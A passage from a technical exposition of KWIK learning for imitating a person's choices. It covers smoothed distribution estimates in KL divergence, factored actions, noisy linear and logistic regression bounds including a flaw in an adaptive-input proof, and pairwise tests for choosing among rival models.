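The Laplace estimate is further from the truth in total variation than the raw frequencies are, because it lowers A's probability by almost 0.05. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) shows this trade-off by dividing the KL error of a smoothed estimate into three parts. The first is the squared Hellinger distance between the raw frequencies and the truth, which does not depend on λ. The second comes from lowering the probabilities of frequent options and grows with λ. The third comes from options whose frequencies are too low and shrinks as λ grows.

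A short calculation bounds the average KL divergence of the Laplace estimator. The average of 1/(n(a) + 1) is at most 1/((m + 1)P(a)). Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of ln(P(a)/Q(a)) is therefore at most ln((m + N)/(m + 1)). This bound is the same for every option, so it applies to the average KL divergence too. For ten options and 497 observations, it is 0.018, however rare some of the options are.

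KWIK learning requires a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, which is stronger than a limit on the average. Markov's inequality converts a limit on the average into one of this kind by dividing it by δ, so a limit of 0.018 becomes 0.36 at δ = 0.05 and 36 at δ = 0.0005. Much of the recent work on KL estimation aims for limits that depend on ln(1/δ) instead, as Hoeffding's inequality does for a coin. In 2023, *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* described the number of observations required as "surprisingly ill-understood" and gave bounds for the Laplace estimator.

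*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) uses known results on total variation to show that, for any estimator, there is some distribution on which the KL error is at least of order (N + ln(1/δ))/m. For a fixed person and a large enough m, even raw frequencies reach this rate, with N replaced by the number of options that the person ever picks. How large m must be depends on the rarest of those options. Just to see an option of probability 0.001 at least once, with probability 0.95, takes about 3,000 observations.

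No estimator can reach the same rate for every person when δ is very small. Suppose the learner sees A on all m occasions. Another option might still have probability q = ln(1/δ)/m, because a run of m As would then have probability of about δ. The learner can reserve some probability for the N − 1 unseen options, but it can't tell which to favour, and at least one must get no more than an equal share. If the option with the smallest share is the person's second option, the KL divergence is about q ln(N − 1), even when the learner reserves the best total amount. The term in ln(1/δ) is therefore multiplied by about ln N.

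The best amount to set aside in this example is q itself, which grows with ln(1/δ), so a learner should smooth more when the required confidence is higher. In the estimators from *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, λ can depend on the required confidence, the data, or both. Data-dependent smoothing also helps with the average error. According to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, a version by Braess and Sauer (2004) reaches the best possible average rate.

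The KL divergence is always finite if the two distributions are swapped so that the observed frequencies come first, since any option the person has picked must have a positive true probability. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) gives bounds on this divergence that improve on the classical one for every sample size and number of options, with a greater improvement when there are many options. The bounds also lead to tighter limits on the ℓ1 distance. They don't measure the error from giving zero probability to an option the person might pick, so a learner that needs finite KL divergence in the original order still has to smooth its estimates.

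### Actions made of parts

N can be very large when an action consists of several decisions. The travel agent in Cohen and colleagues' example might make ten yes-or-no decisions for each request, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. A learner that treats these as the sides of one die needs (1,024 ln 2 + ln 20)/0.02, or 35,639, observations to estimate the distribution to within 0.1 with δ = 0.05.

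If she makes the ten decisions independently, the learner only has to estimate ten probabilities. It predicts the probability of each combination by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, a step known as output combination. The error for the whole action, measured in total variation distance, is at most the sum of the errors of the parts. One option is therefore to estimate each probability to within 0.01, which keeps the total error within 0.1. By the coin bound, this takes 29,958 observations, only slightly fewer than before.

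KL divergence gives a much better count because it adds up exactly over independent parts. For one yes-or-no decision, the KL divergence with the observed frequency in first place exceeds ln(2k/δ)/m with probability at most δ/k, where k is the number of parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total over all k parts is therefore at most k ln(2k/δ)/m. Pinsker's inequality converts this to total variation, and the whole action is within ε after

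m = (k/(2ε²)) ln(2k/δ)

observations. For the travel agent this is 2,996, about a twelfth of the count for a die with 1,024 sides. With 20 decisions instead of ten, it would be 6,685, while the number of combinations would pass a million.

The learner needs less data because it uses the independence of the decisions. A learner that records only how often each complete combination appears would still need to see a large share of the 1,024 combinations, even if the travel agent made every decision separately.

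Different parts of an action may also depend on different inputs. Suppose the agent's decision about the star depends only on which of 20 clients is asking, and the decision about vegetarian dishes only on the day of the week. The cross-product algorithm of Li and colleagues runs a separate learner for each part and defers whenever any of them does. Each deferral occurs because at least one part still needs data, so the KWIK bound is at most the sum of the parts' bounds. In this example, the algorithm has to learn 20 + 7 = 27 probabilities. Without this structure, it would have to learn a separate distribution over four possible actions for each of the 140 combinations of client and day. Balsubramani lists such products among the general ways of building a KWIK-learnable class from simpler ones.

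Other actions do not divide into independent parts. Suppose the agent ranks five restaurants for a client. There are 120 possible orders, and with no further assumptions the learner has to treat them as a 120-sided die, which takes 4,309 observations at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Learning separately which restaurant comes in each place could take fewer observations, but the places are not independent, because a restaurant in first place can't also be in second. If all 120 orders are equally likely, a learner that treats the places as independent spreads its probability evenly over 5⁵ = 3,125 lists, most of which name some restaurant twice. Only 3.8% of its probability goes to valid rankings, so its total variation error is 0.96 however much data it has.

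Independence is thus a realizability assumption, and rankings violate it. A learner can allow for some dependence with a moderate increase in the number of probabilities it estimates. If each of the travel agent's ten decisions depends only on the one before it, there is one probability for the first decision and two for each of the other nine, or 19 in all. If each decision can depend on all the earlier ones, the number rises to 1,023, the same as with no assumed structure.

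## Noisy linear regression: sharing evidence between situations

A learner with a separate record for each situation gains nothing from the similarities between them. Linear regression lets an observation in one situation count towards others. The learner describes each input x by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the target is a weighted sum of them:

y = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

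The weights θ are unknown but the same for every input, so a learner that has found them can make predictions for inputs it has never seen.

### Without noise

Suppose first that each deferral reveals y exactly. The learner stores every input on which it defers, together with the output. If a new input is a linear combination of stored inputs, its output is the same combination of the stored outputs, so the learner commits to that value; otherwise it defers.

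For example, let θ be (0.5, 0.4). The learner defers on (1, 0) and sees 0.5, then defers on (0.8, 0.6) and sees 0.64. The input (0, 0.6) is new, but it equals the second stored input minus 0.8 times the first, so its output must be 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

Each deferral adds an input that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. With d features there can be at most d such inputs, so the KWIK bound is d, regardless of ε, δ and the number of situations.

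The bound can be lower still. Amin, Kearns and Syed (2011), in *Graphical Models for Bandit Problems*, use KWIK regression to choose flight advertisements. The click rate depends on six variables: two cities in the user's query, and two cities, a price level and a hotel brand in the advertisement. They assume the rate is a sum of four functions, each of only two or three of these variables. With 50 cities, three price levels and three hotel options, a full table would have 56 million entries, while the four functions have 12,950 in total. Some of those entries are redundant, since adding a constant to one function and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged. The number of deferrals depends on the rank, the number of independent directions among the inputs, which is 12,700 here.

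Features can also describe how a situation and an option interact. In *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* (2013), Abernethy, Amin and colleagues multiply each feature of a web user by each feature of an advertisement and give each result its own weight. The model remains linear in the weights, but 20 user features and 20 advertisement features require 400 weights.

### Choices as noisy observations

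With noise, a learner that defers observes z = θ·x + η, where the error η is bounded and averages zero. A person's choice between A and B fits this model if A is recorded as 1, B as 0, and the probability p of picking A is θ·x. The error is then 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so it averages zero. For a choice among N options, the learner can run one regression per option.

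The noiseless rule now fails badly. Suppose the learner has seen one choice at (1, 0) and one at (0.99, 0.1), and the next input is (0, 0.6). That input equals 6 times the second stored input minus 5.94 times the first. If the person picked B the first time and A the second, the learner predicts a probability of 6. The two stored inputs are so similar that comparing the choices gives little information about the effect of the second feature, and the large multipliers magnify the noise in those choices.

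Repeating observations reduces the noise, but the learner also needs a way to measure whether it has enough of them for a particular new input. Strehl and Littman (2007) devised one in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, before the KWIK framework had its name.

### The Strehl–Littman algorithm

The algorithm assumes that θ and every input have length at most 1. It puts the stored inputs in the rows of a matrix X and finds d perpendicular eigenvectors of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the stored inputs along its eigenvector, and a direction counts as well sampled if its eigenvalue is at least 1. For each new input x, the algorithm computes two vectors.

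- q̄ has one entry for each stored input. Its entries are the smallest weights that write the well-sampled part of x as a combination of stored inputs.
- ū is the part of x that lies in the poorly sampled directions.

If the length of q̄ is at most a threshold α₁ and the length of ū is at most α₂, the learner finds the weights θ̂, of length at most 1, that minimize the squared error on its observations, and predicts θ̂·x. Otherwise it defers and stores the new observation.

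The two-feature example shows why the algorithm needs both measures. Suppose the learner has 400 observations at (1, 0) and no others.

| Stored observations | New input | Length of q̄ | Length of ū |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0 |
| 400 at (1, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 400 at (1, 0) and 50 at (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.141 | 0 |
| 400 at (1, 0) and 50 at (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | 0.147 | 0 |

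In the first row, q̄ spreads its weight over 400 observations, so their errors largely cancel. In the second row, q̄ is zero even though the learner knows nothing about the second feature, so a rule that checked only q̄ would make a prediction there.

After 50 observations at (0.8, 0.6), the learner has sampled both directions well enough to estimate the output at (0, 0.6), an input it has never seen. It subtracts 0.8 times the average output at (1, 0) from the average at (0.8, 0.6). For yes-or-no choices, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most half the length of q̄, or 0.073. The limit for the average of the 50 choices at (0.8, 0.6) alone is 0.071. The subtraction adds little noise because the average at (1, 0) comes from 400 observations.

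Two lemmas turn these measures into a KWIK bound. Let Δ² be the sum, over the stored inputs, of the squared differences between θ̂'s predictions and the true outputs. The first lemma states that the error at a new input is at most

‖q̄‖Δ + 2‖ū‖,

where ‖·‖ means length. The first term covers the part of x that is a combination of stored inputs, and the second covers the rest, where θ̂ and θ could differ by as much as 2. The second lemma limits the number of deferrals to about d/α₁² + d/α₂², up to logarithms. Every deferral adds evidence in some direction that was short of it, and there are only d directions to fill.

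The proof still has to bound Δ, which is difficult because θ̂ depends on the noise. Any alternative θ′ fixed in advance has a larger expected squared error than the true θ, and the difference is exactly the Δ² of θ′. The learner therefore chooses θ′ over θ only if random fluctuations in the errors are at least as large as this difference. Since it could choose any θ′, the proof covers the space of possible weights with a grid and applies the union bound to the grid points. A grid with spacing proportional to ε has about (1/ε)ᵈ points, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to d. Over m observations, Hoeffding's inequality then bounds all the fluctuations by about √(md), so the Δ² of θ̂ is also at most about √(md).

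Accuracy therefore requires α₁²√(md) to be at most about ε². Substituting m ≈ d/α₁² gives α₁ ≈ ε²/d and a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means "up to logarithmic factors". At d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is ten million deferrals, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The ridge version

Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, replaced the two measures with one. Their algorithm uses ridge regression, which pulls the estimated weights slightly towards zero so that there is a unique answer even with little data. It keeps a matrix

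Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Q starts as I and shrinks in each direction as evidence accumulates there. The estimate is θ̂ = Q(x₁z₁ + … + x_m z_m). The learner predicts θ̂·x if ‖Qx‖ is below a threshold α₀ and defers otherwise. It can update Q after each observation without storing the past inputs, so the work per step stays proportional to d².

The prediction error has two parts. One is the pull towards zero, which contributes at most ‖Qx‖ times the length of θ. The other is a weighted sum of the observation errors η₁, …, η_m, in which η_i has weight xᵀQx_i. The squares of these weights add up to at most xᵀQx, which is at most ‖Qx‖ for inputs of length 1 or less. Both parts are therefore small when ‖Qx‖ is small.

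The limit on deferrals comes from the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries.

1. The trace starts at d and always remains positive.
2. A deferral on x lowers it by ‖Qx‖²/(1 + xᵀQx), which is at least ½‖Qx‖².
3. The learner defers only when ‖Qx‖ is at least α₀, so each deferral lowers the trace by at least ½α₀².
4. There can therefore be at most 2d/α₀² deferrals.

In the example, the trace starts at 2. The 400 observations at (1, 0) reduce it to 1.0025, and half of that fall comes from the first one. The next 50, at (0.8, 0.6), reduce it to 0.059. Over those 50 observations, ‖Qx‖ at the input (0, 0.6) drops from 0.6 to 0.034.

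Walsh and colleagues set α₀ proportional to ε², up to a logarithmic factor. Their theorem then gives a KWIK bound of about d/ε⁴, which they present as an improvement on Strehl and Littman's bound by a factor of nearly d².

They also tested the algorithm on Stocks, a simulated trading task with three sectors of two stocks each. The program receives only the total reward from everything it owns and must infer each holding's contribution. Over 20 runs of 250 steps, two learners based on the ridge method found good policies faster than one based on Strehl and Littman's. A learner with a separate table entry for every combination took far longer, and a regression that explored by occasionally acting randomly failed to find the correct model. The threshold in these runs was 1, far too large for the theorem to guarantee any useful accuracy. The experiment therefore supports the method as a way of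 exploring but does not test the claimed number of deferrals.

The same paper also applies regression to outcomes that the learner can't tell apart. For example, if an action makes a robot hold either X or Y, and the robot already holds both, the learner can't see which effect occurred. Counting fails here because the learner doesn't know which count to raise. Regression still works because the probability of a group of indistinguishable outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. An imitator can use the same method when it learns that a person picked a vegetarian restaurant but not which one.

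### Inputs chosen after seeing the noise

The claimed improvement did not last. In the 2011 journal version of *Knows What It Knows*, Li and colleagues describe the later results as "on par" with d³/ε⁴. The conference paper's abstract claims better "complexity bounds", but Walsh and colleagues' technical report, which has the same title, claims only better "computational and storage complexity bounds" in its abstract. The narrower wording is consistent with the claim about deferrals having been withdrawn, and a gap in the proof would explain why.

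The proof bounds the weighted sum of errors with Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to observations that depend on the past. Azuma's inequality requires each weight to be fixed before the error it multiplies. But the weight of η_i is xᵀQx_i, and Q depends on the inputs stored after step i. An adaptive environment can choose those inputs and the new input x after seeing η_i, so the weight can depend on η_i.

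A single situation is enough to show the effect. Suppose a person picks A or B with equal probability, and the environment repeats the situation only if the first choice was B. The learner averages the choices, counting A as 1 and B as 0. If the first choice is A, the average is 1. If it is B, the average after the second choice is ½ or 0. The expected average is 0.625, although the true probability of A is 0.5. The first error has weight 1 when it is positive and ½ when it is negative, so the errors no longer cancel.

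In many dimensions, the larger danger is how the new input is chosen. Suppose d is 100, every true weight is zero, and each observation is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner sees each of the 100 feature directions 1,000 times and averages the observations for each. For any input of length 1 fixed in advance, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or 0.032, and exceeds 0.1 less than 0.2% of the time. But the errors in the 100 weights together form a vector of length about √(100/1000), or 0.32. An adaptive environment can use θ and all past observations to choose the input of length 1 that points along this vector, which makes the prediction wrong by about 0.32.

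The ridge test cannot prevent this, because ‖Qx‖ is the same for both inputs. When d is small, the proof's constants keep the error below ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error on such an input exceeds ε from roughly 350 dimensions, and the stated theorem then fails for adaptive environments.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when an experimenter uses earlier results to decide what to measure next. In *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017) note that the resulting biases can persist even with unlimited data, and they develop a correction that trades bias for variance. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) proposes another correction, which gives more precise estimates in directions with more data. The confidence intervals in both papers become exact only as the sample grows, whereas a KWIK learner needs a guarantee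 that already holds when it commits to a prediction.

### Oblivious inputs

This difficulty disappears if the environment fixes all its inputs in advance. The ridge learner decides whether to defer based only on the inputs, not the observations, so fixing the inputs also fixes which ones the learner stores. All the weights are then determined before any noise occurs, and Azuma's inequality applies.

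The trace argument does not limit how many predictions the learner makes, because a committed prediction brings no observation and leaves Q unchanged. Each of these predictions could fail. If the run has at most T steps, the learner can allow each prediction a failure probability of δ/T. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009) obtained a bound of this kind in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, of order d ln(T/δ)/ε² up to further logarithmic factors.

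Their dependence on d and ε is better than the trace argument's because of two changes. The first is to test xᵀQx, which is what limits the noise, instead of ‖Qx‖. After 400 observations at (1, 0), the input (0.99, 0.05) has ‖Qx‖ = 0.050 but xᵀQx = 0.005, because its unexplored component is small and xᵀQx squares it.

The second change is to track the determinant of Q⁻¹ instead of the trace of Q. Each deferral multiplies this determinant by 1 + xᵀQx. It starts at 1, and after m observations of inputs no longer than 1 it is at most (1 + m/d)ᵈ. If the learner defers only when xᵀQx exceeds some threshold u, then

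m ln(1 + u) ≤ d ln(1 + m/d).

For small u, this makes m about d/u, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with 2d/α₀² from the trace argument. The noise in a prediction is about √u, so u must be proportional to ε², which makes m proportional to d/ε².

The bound grows without limit as the run length T increases, though only logarithmically. A true KWIK bound must hold for runs of any length.

### Confidence ellipsoids

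Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a guarantee that covers adaptive inputs and unlimited runs together. Instead of limiting the error at one input, they limit the error in the whole weight vector. For yes-or-no choices and a θ of length at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ the true θ satisfies

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀQ⁻¹(θ̂ − θ) ≤ β², where β = 1 + ½√(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + m/d)),

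after every number of observations m at once. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in well-sampled directions and wide in the others. It is the many-dimensional counterpart of a confidence sequence.

The proof avoids the trouble with Azuma's inequality by working with the sum of x_iη_i, where the environment must choose the input x_i before the error η_i occurs. The proof uses Q only afterwards, to measure the length of the sum. Strehl and Littman's covering argument is safe for a similar reason, since for each fixed θ′ on the grid, the weight of η_i depends only on x_i and θ′.

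Inside the ellipsoid, the error at any input x is at most β√(xᵀQx), even if the environment chose x with full knowledge of the noise. The learner therefore commits when β√(xᵀQx) is at most ε. Every deferral has xᵀQx above ε²/β², and the determinant argument gives

m ≤ d ln(1 + m/d) / ln(1 + ε²/β²).

Since β² is proportional to d, up to logarithms, the KWIK bound is Õ(d²/ε²). The learner gains an observation only when it defers, so m counts deferrals, and the bound does not depend on the length of the run.

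The ellipsoid also explains the words "on par". If the ridge learner keeps its test on ‖Qx‖ and its trace argument but has to handle adaptive inputs, its error is at most β√α₀, so it must set α₀ to about ε²/d. Then 2d/α₀² becomes about 2d³/ε⁴, the same rate as Strehl and Littman's.

The next table compares these rules with separate coins when the features are yes-or-no answers, scaled so that no input vector is longer than 1. The figures are guaranteed limits on the number of deferrals, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

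| Yes-or-no features | Possible situations | Separate coins | Linear, oblivious inputs, T = 1 million | Linear, adaptive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 545,000 | 151,000 | 423,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 921 million | 302,000 | 1.69 million |

With 10 features, sharing evidence barely improves the guarantee against an adaptive environment, but with 20 it reduces the limit by a factor of more than 500. The benefit grows because each added feature doubles the number of situations but adds only one weight.

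When the situations are unrelated, using the ellipsoid makes the learner defer more often than necessary. With ten situations that each have a separate weight, the learner defers about 3,200 times in each one, while the coin bound requires 300. The extra observations keep predictions accurate for mixtures of the ten situations, which may never arise.

An imitator's inputs usually fall between the oblivious and adaptive cases. The next situation often depends on the person's choice, so the inputs are not fixed in advance and the oblivious bound does not strictly apply. But in an ordinary task no one picks situations to match the learner's errors, a possibility the adaptive bound allows for.

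### How many deferrals are unavoidable

Learning separate coins is a special case of linear regression, which gives a lower bound on the number of observations needed. Suppose the environment uses only the d inputs that have a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The expected output at the i-th input is θ_i, so observations there give no information about the other weights. By the two-coin argument, each weight takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² observations, so all d together take at least on the order of d ln(1/δ)/ε². Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' rate for oblivious inputs is therefore the best possible in d and ε, up to logarithmic factors.

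The minimum is higher against an adaptive environment that can present any input of length up to 1. Suppose the learner's rule for deferring is deterministic.

1. The environment keeps presenting inputs on which the learner would defer. After at most B deferrals, where B is the KWIK bound, no such input is left.
2. The learner would now commit on every input. Because the environment knows θ, it can pick the input with the largest error. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's predictions must be within ε of the truth on all inputs at once.
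3. Take any weight vector θ′ that agrees with all these predictions to within ε. It differs from θ by at most 2ε on every input of length 1, so its distance from θ is at most 2ε. The learner has in effect located the whole vector.
4. Now suppose that each weight is either 5ε/√d or −5ε/√d. Each wrong sign in θ′ adds at least 25ε²/d to its squared distance from θ, so θ′ can have at most 16% of the signs wrong.
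5. Finding one sign is a two-coin problem with a bias of order ε/√d, which takes on the order of d/ε² observations. An input of length 1 has to divide that length among the features, so one observation cannot inform the learner fully about several weights. The d signs together take on the order of d²/ε² observations.

The ellipsoid rule therefore has the best possible rate against adaptive inputs, up to logarithmic factors. The rate has an additional factor of d compared with oblivious inputs because the learner must be right on whichever input the environment chooses after seeing the noise.

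### Logistic and softmax choice

A linear formula can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. With θ = (0.5, 0.4), the input (−0.6, 0) would get a probability of −0.3, so the linear model is realizable only if such inputs never occur. Models of human choice usually avoid the problem by making the log odds linear:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)).

This is logistic regression, which *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses with a single feature, the difference in value between two options. For N options, the softmax model gives option a, with features x_a, a probability proportional to e^(θ·x_a). Every option has a positive probability, so the KL divergence from the person's distribution is always finite. The model also assumes that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available.

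In 2013, Abernethy and colleagues called noisy linear regression the richest problem with a known KWIK algorithm. The ellipsoid method extends to logistic choice, but the logistic curve makes it harder to count how often the learner will say "I don't know". The curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is ¼ at p = ½ and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Where the slope is close to zero, large changes in θ·x hardly alter the person's choices, so the choices contain little information about θ.

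Filippi, Cappé and colleagues (2010), in *Parametric Bandits*, handled this by assuming the smallest slope everywhere. If θ·x ranges from −5 to 5, p ranges from 0.0067 to 0.9933, and the smallest slope is 0.0066, or 1/150. This makes the confidence interval for θ·x 150 times wider. Converting back to probabilities multiplies the width by the slope, which is at most ¼, leaving a factor of about 38. The number of deferrals grows with the square of the width, so it is about 1,400 times that of the linear model.

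This is far too pessimistic. Where the curve is flat, the person is nearly deterministic and an error in θ·x hardly changes p. The observed frequency of A also varies least there, as with a single coin, so fewer choices are enough where the older analysis is most pessimistic.

In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) corrected the analysis by weighting each stored input by the variance of the choice made there. They proved an ellipsoid bound that uses this variance, as Bernstein's inequality does for a single coin. They studied bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly picks options to collect as much reward as possible. In their bound on lost reward, the factor of 150 moves from the main term, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds, to a secondary one. For a KWIK learner that uses the same ellipsoid, the factor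 similarly moves from the part of the count that grows as 1/ε² to a part that grows only as 1/ε.

*A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) builds the set of plausible weights from likelihood ratios, much as the betting method does for a single probability. A weight vector stays in the set as long as it fits the observed choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In earlier bounds for yes-or-no choices, the allowed gap in fit grew as a power of the assumed limit on the length of θ, but here it does not. An imitator can therefore allow for people with very strong preferences without deferring much more often with everyone else.

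The softmax model needs more data when the features describe only the situation and not the options. Each option then has its own weight vector, and since only differences between options matter, the learner must estimate (N − 1)d weights. Ten options and 20 features give 180 weights. If the features also describe the options, as in Abernethy and colleagues' products of user and advertisement features, all the options can share one set of weights, whose size does not depend on N.

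## Choosing among rival models of a random source

Regression works only if the learner has the right features. More generally, a learner may have several models of a person's choices, each giving a probability for every choice in every situation, without knowing which model is correct. The learner then has to find the right one, or at least rule out enough of the others to predict accurately.

Choosing among K rival models is easy when there is no noise and each model predicts one definite output. The learner keeps a list of the models, commits to a prediction when every model on the list agrees, and otherwise defers. After deferring, it observes the output and removes every model that predicted something else. Each deferral removes at least one model, so the learner defers at most K − 1 times.

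Elimination fails when the models predict probabilities, since no single choice can rule out either a model that gives option A a 70% chance or one that gives it 50%. Even ten choices with seven As and three Bs, which match the 70% model exactly, are only 2.3 times as likely under that model as under the 50% model.

### Two models

Li and colleagues' noisy union algorithm keeps a score for each model and waits until the scores are reliable. It records A as 1 and B as 0, and handles each input as follows.

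1. If the two predictions are within ε of each other, the learner commits to their midpoint.
2. Otherwise it defers and sees the person's choice. It adds to each model's score the squared difference between the model's prediction and the recorded choice.
3. After m of these deferrals, it drops the model with the higher score and uses the other from then on.

Suppose a person picks A 70% of the time. Each A adds a squared error of 0.09 to the score of the 70% model, and each B adds 0.49. The 50% model's score rises by 0.25 either way. The 70% model therefore averages 0.21 per choice, which is 0.04 lower than the 50% model's average. This gap is the square of the 0.2 difference between their predictions. In general, a prediction that is off by g has an average squared error g² higher than that of the true probability. Absolute errors would favour the wrong model, because a model that always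 predicts A has an average absolute error of 0.3 for this person, compared with 0.42 for the correct model.

The two models may themselves be learners, such as a dice learner and a regression. The algorithm then defers whenever either one does, and compares their predictions when both make one. Suppose the correct submodel's predictions are within ε/4 of the person's true probability. We can then derive m, the number of comparisons, in four steps.

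1. On a comparison round, the predictions differ by some g greater than ε. Let D be the wrong submodel's squared error minus the correct one's. If the correct submodel were exact, D would average g². An error of up to ε/4 lowers this average to no less than g(g − ε/2), which is at least g²/2.
2. D has two possible values, one for each choice, and they are 2g apart. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality then limits the average of e^(−D/2) to e^(−g²/4 + g²/8) = e^(−g²/8), which is less than e^(−ε²/8).
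3. These factors multiply over m rounds. The correct submodel can lose only if the sum of the Ds is zero or less, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most e^(−mε²/8).
4. The run can go wrong through either submodel or through the comparison. Allowing each a failure probability of δ/3 gives

m = (8/ε²) ln(3/δ).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,275 deferrals, in addition to those needed to learn the submodels. The count holds even in an adaptive environment, because both predictions are fixed before the person chooses. The ridge regression proof lacked this property.

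Many of these comparisons are needed only because the submodels may be imprecise. A learner that starts with two fully specified models, one of them exactly right, needs at most (2/ε²) ln(1/δ) comparisons, or 600. If the two models always differ by 0.2, as the 70% and 50% models do, it needs at most 150.

The learner also has reason to ignore rounds on which the submodels nearly agree, because their estimates are imprecise. Suppose the person picks A 70% of the time in some situation, the correct submodel has estimated 0.68, and the wrong one happens to predict exactly 0.70. The wrong submodel then has the lower average error, and enough such rounds could make the learner drop the correct one.

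### K models and pairwise tests

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem*, extended the method to any number of models. In their example, a newcomer to a town learns which of several weather forecasters to trust by comparing their stated chances of rain with what happens each day. Estimating the chance of rain separately for each kind of day would require observations of every kind. Comparing the forecasters avoids this, so the number of deferrals depends on the number of forecasters rather than the number of kinds of day.

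The learner runs all K submodels, each with accuracy ε/8 and failure probability δ/(K + 1). If any submodel defers, the learner defers too and passes the observation to every submodel that deferred. If all the predictions lie within ε of one another, the learner predicts the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Otherwise it defers and uses the person's choice to update a separate test for each pair of submodels whose predictions differ by at least ε/2. When a pair has m such observations, the learner drops the submodel with the larger total squared error.

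The ε/2 threshold keeps the number of deferrals proportional to K, even though there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of submodels. When the highest and lowest predictions are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the correct submodel's prediction, so each such deferral advances at least one test that involves the correct submodel. There are only K − 1 of these tests, and each drops the wrong submodel after m observations unless the test fails. A test between two wrong submodels can drop either one without harm.

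The learner thus defers at most (K − 1)m times because of disagreement. With m of order (1/ε²) ln(K/δ), the KWIK bound is of order

(K/ε²) ln(K/δ), plus the sum of the submodels' own bounds.

For fully specified models, the calculation for two models also applies, with ε/2 as the smallest difference, and m = (8/ε²) ln((K − 1)/δ) is enough. With ten models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner defers at most about 37,400 times.

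The submodels' own bounds can be much larger. Suppose an imitator describes each situation by 40 yes-or-no facts and knows that the person's choice between A and B depends on only three of them, but not which three. Each of the 9,880 possible sets of three facts needs a submodel that estimates eight probabilities. Each submodel must be accurate to ε/8, which takes about 64 times as many observations as accuracy ε would. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit is about 4.5 billion deferrals, most of them for the submodels. Learning a separate probability for each of the 2⁴⁰ situations would raise the limit to about 1.7 quadrillion.

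In this example, the submodels with the wrong facts are trying to estimate probabilities that may not be stable, because their inputs lack the fact that matters. They must still stop deferring eventually, or the learner could never commit, so it is useful that Li and colleagues require the limit on deferrals to hold even without realizability. The learner as a whole still needs one correct submodel. If every submodel gives A a probability of 0.7 in a situation where the person picks it 20% of the time, the learner commits to 0.7 at once and never observes a choice there that could correct it.

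Diuk and colleagues also sketch a proof that comparing models requires at least on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) extra deferrals. In their construction, the inputs force the learner to eliminate the K − 1 wrong models one at a time. Each elimination is as hard as telling which of two random sources has the higher average, which takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² observations. The ln K term arises because the probability of making even one mistake across all the eliminations must be at most δ.

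### Tests on simulated tasks and a robot

Diuk and colleagues tested the method in reinforcement learning, where the program had to discover which variables affect which others. They compared it with an earlier algorithm for this problem, whose bound grew as K², and with a program that received the correct structure in advance.

In the simulated stock-trading task that Walsh and colleagues also used, the new program matched the program that had the correct structure, to within the margin of error over ten runs. The older algorithm took longer to find a good policy. The second task was to keep a ring of eight computers running, where each machine's chance of failing rises by 0.3 for each neighbour that is down. A machine's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, so there are 56 possible sets of three machines to choose from. The new program was again much faster than the older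 one, but slower than the program that had the correct structure.

The third test used a LEGO robot on a surface where the effect of each command depended on the terrain. The robot had four candidate maps of the terrain, one of them correct. Using the pairwise tests, it found the correct map and reached the same policy as a robot given that map from the start. A robot that combined all four maps into one very detailed map also learned to reach the goal, but much less efficiently, because it had to learn about each small region separately. A robot with a wrong map never reached the goal.

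These programs used far fewer comparisons than the theory requires. The researchers set m to 7 for the stocks, 50 for the computers and 10 for the robot. They chose 7 because it was the smallest value that led to an optimal policy. With 56 submodels, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation above would require an m of about 35,000. The results show that choosing among models can work well with little data when the wrong models are clearly wrong, but the results don't test the guarantee.

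### A Bayesian learner

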